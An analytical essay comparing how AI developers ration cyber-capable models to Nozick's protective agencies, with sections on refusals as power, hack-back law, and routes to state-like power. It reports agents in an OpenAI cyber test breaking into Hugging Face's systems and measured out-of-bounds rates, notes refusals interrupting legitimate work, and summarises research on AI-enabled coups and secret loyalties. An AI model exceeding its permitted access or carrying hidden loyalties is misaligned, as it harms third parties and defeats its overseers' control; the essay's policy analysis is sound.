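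### How developers ration their strongest models

Finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or to break in. A model that can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, is useful to both a bank's security team and a thief. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, therefore give their most capable cyber models only to customers they have checked.

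Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's warning that such capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely." Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners that received the model first, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations that could meet its security requirements. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the new organisations came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, telecoms and healthcare providers.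 Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to the later Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access to the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the filters that screen other users' requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security work. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, carried out 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers could use, carried out 95 percent. Applicants have to prove their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal statements.

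In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Blue customers later. The widely released version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write sample exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

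In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that selected Red customers received it first and that all approved Red customers would get it over the following weeks.

The checks are not always demanding. Max Justicz, an engineer who used Blue access to find a severe flaw in the Ubuntu operating system, told Fernholz in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that he had joined by uploading a photo of his driver's licence.

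### How far cyber defence behaves like Nozick's market

In cyber defence, as in Nozick's market, the value of protection depends on how strong other people are. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender repairs every flaw his model finds, and an attacker's model then searches for the rest. Each model finds a fixed share of the flaws, independently of the other. The table shows how many flaws the attacker can use.

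| Share of flaws the defender's model finds | Attacker's model finds 60% | Attacker's model finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 36 |
| 90% | 6 | 9 |

A defender who switches to the better model removes 18 usable flaws if the attacker has the weaker tool and 27 if the attacker has the stronger one. So defenders have more reason to buy the best model each time attackers' tools improve.

The number of clients is also growing. Anthropic's programme grew from about 50 to about 200 organisations in two months, and Fernholz reports that OpenAI counts "thousands" of professionals in Daybreak. Consultancies and security firms resell the protection. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* names Accenture and IBM among its partners, and Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that participating vendors may use the models in products for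 their own customers. A company may therefore rely on OpenAI's model without dealing with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

But AI developers lack the costly disputes that lead Nozick's customers to join a single agency. OpenAI and Anthropic do not fight over their customers' quarrels, so a firm's smaller size does not put its customers at a disadvantage. Customers can also buy from both. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were among Anthropic's first partners, and both already use GPT-6 Cyber. One developer might still come to dominate because the best models are expensive to build, but that would be an ordinary monopoly.

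Some of the benefit also reaches people who buy nothing. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. When Mozilla fixes one of them, everyone who updates the browser is safer. Nozick's agency, by contrast, can make outsiders less safe by protecting its clients.

Better models can also help attackers, so the developers' effect on outsiders is not all good. OpenAI says it sees more attempts to use its models to cause harm as they become more capable. According to Fernholz, defenders can feel that the developers have given them more work than they have the resources to do. Selling protection against attacks that one's own models can make easier uncomfortably resembles the Mafia's business, but it isn't extortion by Nozick's test, because AI developers have many reasons to build capable models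 besides selling protection against them.

OpenAI also subsidises some protection. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software. Nozick's agency similarly gives independents cheap policies, but it does so to compensate them for being stopped from protecting themselves, and OpenAI has not stopped anyone from doing that. A better argument that OpenAI owes outsiders anything is that its products put them at risk. A six-month subsidy for certain kinds of organisation would not compensate everyone at risk.

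### Refusals as a form of power

An AI developer lacks the powers that would make it a state. If a hospital accuses someone of stealing its records, OpenAI's models can help the hospital examine the evidence, but a court decides whether the accused is guilty. OpenAI can close the accused person's account but cannot fine or imprison him. It also cannot forbid the hospital from using another company's software to protect itself. The dominant agency applies its list of approved methods to everyone who punishes its clients, whereas OpenAI's usage rules cover only its own models.

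Within those limits, OpenAI has considerable control over its users. According to *Path to Astra*, it refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk, tracks possible abuse across conversations, and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI admits that it will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that does not seem to involve security.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses the title phrase for computer systems that exercise power over people by substantially determining what they may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. On his account, a person has power over others if he can affect their prospects, options or beliefs. A law punishes a forbidden act after someone commits it, whereas a model that refuses a request removes the option altogether. Developers say that refusals align their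 models with human values. Lazar thinks this is partly true, but that refusals are also a way for developers to govern users.

He measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. A developer's power over cyber defence is modest in degree, since a refused request may delay a security researcher by a few weeks, while Nozick's agency decides whether people may use force at all. The developer's power is also narrow in scope, because it covers only one kind of work. Concentration is the greater worry, since a few companies set the rules for every defender who wants the strongest tools.

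Nozick's theory gives little basis for objecting to this sort of power, because a seller who turns a customer away violates no right, even if the customer has nowhere else to go. Lazar does not think power is bad in itself either, but his account counts the seller's decision as an exercise of power, so people can ask whether it is justified.

Lazar also asks who holds the power that an automated system exercises. Its designers do if they effectively control it. If the system learns its own behaviour and acts too fast for them to control, he thinks the system itself may hold power. OpenAI's control has failed at least once, in July 2026, when agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its newer models appear to keep within their limits more reliably. In tests without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07 percent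 of graded runs, against 5.51 percent for its predecessor. At the lower rate, a million runs would still include about 700 that went out of bounds. Unlike the victims of a careless dominant agency, people harmed by such an agent can turn to courts that the developer does not run.

### Why a victim may not hack back

Most of these differences arise because Nozick's agency develops where there is no government, while AI developers work under states that already claim a monopoly on force.

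The law on counter-hacking, where the victim of an attack breaks into the attacker's computers, shows how that monopoly works. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access computers without authorisation. It exempts authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not counter-hacking by victims. A company that enters a thief's server to delete its stolen files may therefore commit the same offence as the thief. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 also forbids unauthorised access.

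This is close to what Nozick's agency does to independents, and the usual reason for it is also the one he gives. Attackers often work through computers that belong to innocent people, so a victim who strikes back may hit the wrong target. If 1,000 victims struck back and traced the attack correctly nine times out of ten, they would break into the computers of 100 people who had done nothing to them.

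But the state's ban goes further than the agency's, because the American law has no exception for a victim who can prove who attacked him. The state also claims a right to decide that ordinary people lack, which Nozick's agency does not, so the anarchist's complaint about monopoly fully applies to the state. Many attackers live in countries where the victim's police cannot reach them, so a victim who obeys the ban may get no redress. If Nozick's principle of compensation applied to the state, the state would owe such victims protection when the ban disadvantaged them.

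Members of Congress tried to loosen the rule by introducing the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. The bill would have given some victims a defence against criminal charges if they notified the FBI before entering an attacker's network, for example to identify him. Congress did not pass it.

AI may weaken the practical case for the ban. If a model could trace attacks as reliably as the police, a victim who relied on it would no longer be like an independent reading tea leaves, and on Nozick's principles he would be free to act. Under existing law he would still need the state's permission, so better AI alone would not give a developer or its customers a legal right to use force.

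### Three routes to state-like power

States already hold the monopoly on force, so an AI developer could gain state-like power only if a state gave it some of that power, came to depend on it, or failed.

**Delegation.** States already hire AI developers for defence. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry as users of its models. These bodies use the models to look for flaws and test repairs, which requires no special right to use force. Poland's response team used them to help find six flaws in one make of router's software, and the manufacturer fixed them.

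A state could delegate much more. The United States Constitution lets Congress grant letters of marque, which once licensed private ships to attack enemy ships. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2025 would revive them for use against foreign cybercriminals. A developer with such a licence could use force that is illegal for everyone else. But its power would belong to the state, roughly as an agency's rights belong to its clients, and the state could revoke the licence as long as it could manage without the developer.

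**Dependence.** That condition might not last. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month (a token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). If no other supplier could do the same work, NATO's members would find it hard to punish the company for misconduct or refuse its terms.

In the clearest case so far, the government rather than the developer could decide whether a private company's clients were protected. In 2026, Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable to its customers. It later announced that export controls on the model had been lifted, and restored access for a set of American organisations once the United States government approved. A European agency that relies on an American model therefore depends on the United States government as well as on the developer.

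Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, describes a subtler kind of dependence in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025). She defines oligarchy as extreme concentrations of wealth that their owners use to gain and protect lasting personal advantage. She traces the power of technology companies' owners partly to corporate governance rules and partly to services that millions of people cannot avoid using. She writes that the libertarian dream of a minimal state largely overlooks private power, which can arise through the very cooperation that Nozick wanted to encourage (p. 566).

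This criticism is not quite fair to Part I of Nozick's book, which is about private power that grows through voluntary exchange. Nozick calls the result a state and says what it owes to outsiders. But he doesn't say what a company owes people if it controls something they need without controlling force. On his theory, a developer could become indispensable to every hospital and bank in a country and owe them nothing beyond their contracts.

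Cohen also argues that technology oligarchs depend on a strong and wealthy state to enrich themselves, and are working to reorganise its institutions to suit their interests rather than trying to do without government (p. 568). If she is right, a company seems more likely to gain influence over the existing state than to become the state itself, as in Nozick's account.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), explains how citizens might lose their influence over a state even if nobody planned it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people's work. AI could end that dependence, which would then weaken the influence people have through voting and buying. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits would have little incentive to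 represent its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American national income at around 60 percent. If the state taxed all income at the same rate, wages would supply about 60 percent of its revenue, and the state would directly lose that much if all workers refused to work. If labour's share fell to 10 percent, the same refusal would directly reduce the state's revenue by only a tenth.

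Like Nozick's process, this one does not require bad actors. Each company that replaces workers with AI may be acting within its rights, and companies that refuse lose business. Nozick's process ends with everyone in the territory under some form of protection, but Kulveit and colleagues think theirs could leave people unable to influence the institutions they depend on. They also think this could happen even if each AI system did what its designers intended, so a developer's good faith would not rule it out.

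*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), considers deliberate seizures of power. People who try to take over a state have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove the need to persuade them. The paper describes three dangers: leaders might deploy AI systems loyal only to them, someone might build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, and a small group might have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

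Restricted access to cyber models bears directly on the last danger, because a developer that keeps an exploit-writing model from criminals also keeps it for itself and the customers it chooses. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to help build working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers, with proposed patches. Someone seeking power from inside a developer might have kept such findings secret.

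Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties, so that no small group holds them alone. Glasswing and Daybreak do this to some extent by admitting many organisations. But the developer still decides who gets access and on what terms, and its staff may be able to use models that no customer can.

The Sicilian Mafia grew up where the state could not protect property. Something similar might happen if automated attacks came faster than governments could deal with them, or from countries whose governments would not act. Companies would rely on private defenders, and some might hack back even if it was illegal. A developer's counterattack for one client could then hit another developer's client by mistake, giving the second developer a reason to retaliate. Disputes between the clients of different firms would become expensive, and customers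 would have the reason Nozick gives for moving to the strongest firm.

### Rivals, open models and regulation

Competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for security customers now makes it harder for any one developer to become dominant. These companies could collude, as Cowen thought protective agencies might, but they would have to keep customers from getting comparable tools elsewhere.

Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical parameters that make up a model, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it without asking permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by months. No company can restrict access to an ability for long if others will publish something as good within a year.

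However, the lag may let a developer keep its lead even though each of its models soon has an open equivalent. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber on August 10, 2026 and GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, about three months later. If open-weight models are six months behind and OpenAI keeps up this pace, it will have released two better models by the time an open model matches the one from August. A defender using the open model will then be as well equipped as OpenAI's customers were six months earlier, but he will still have a worse tool than they have by then. Since the value of protection depends partly on what others have, the developer can keep its advantage.

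Fernholz reports that security professionals complain that the restrictions put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and use those. Justicz also thinks that OpenAI recently made Daybreak Blue less useful for finding flaws. Nozick's agency can enforce its ban on the people it considers dangerous, but a developer can enforce its rules only on people who use its models, and the criminals it worries about most can use open models instead. So the restrictions work best while open models are too weak to do the same harm.

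Regulation also limits developers, as the export controls on Mythos 5 showed. Cohen is sceptical of regulation because she thinks the traditional tools of economic regulation have little effect on technology oligarchs. Export controls are cruder than rules about prices or mergers, and they evidently did affect Anthropic. They restrain developers on the public's behalf only if the government still answers to the public, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will keep doing so once they no longer need their citizens' work.
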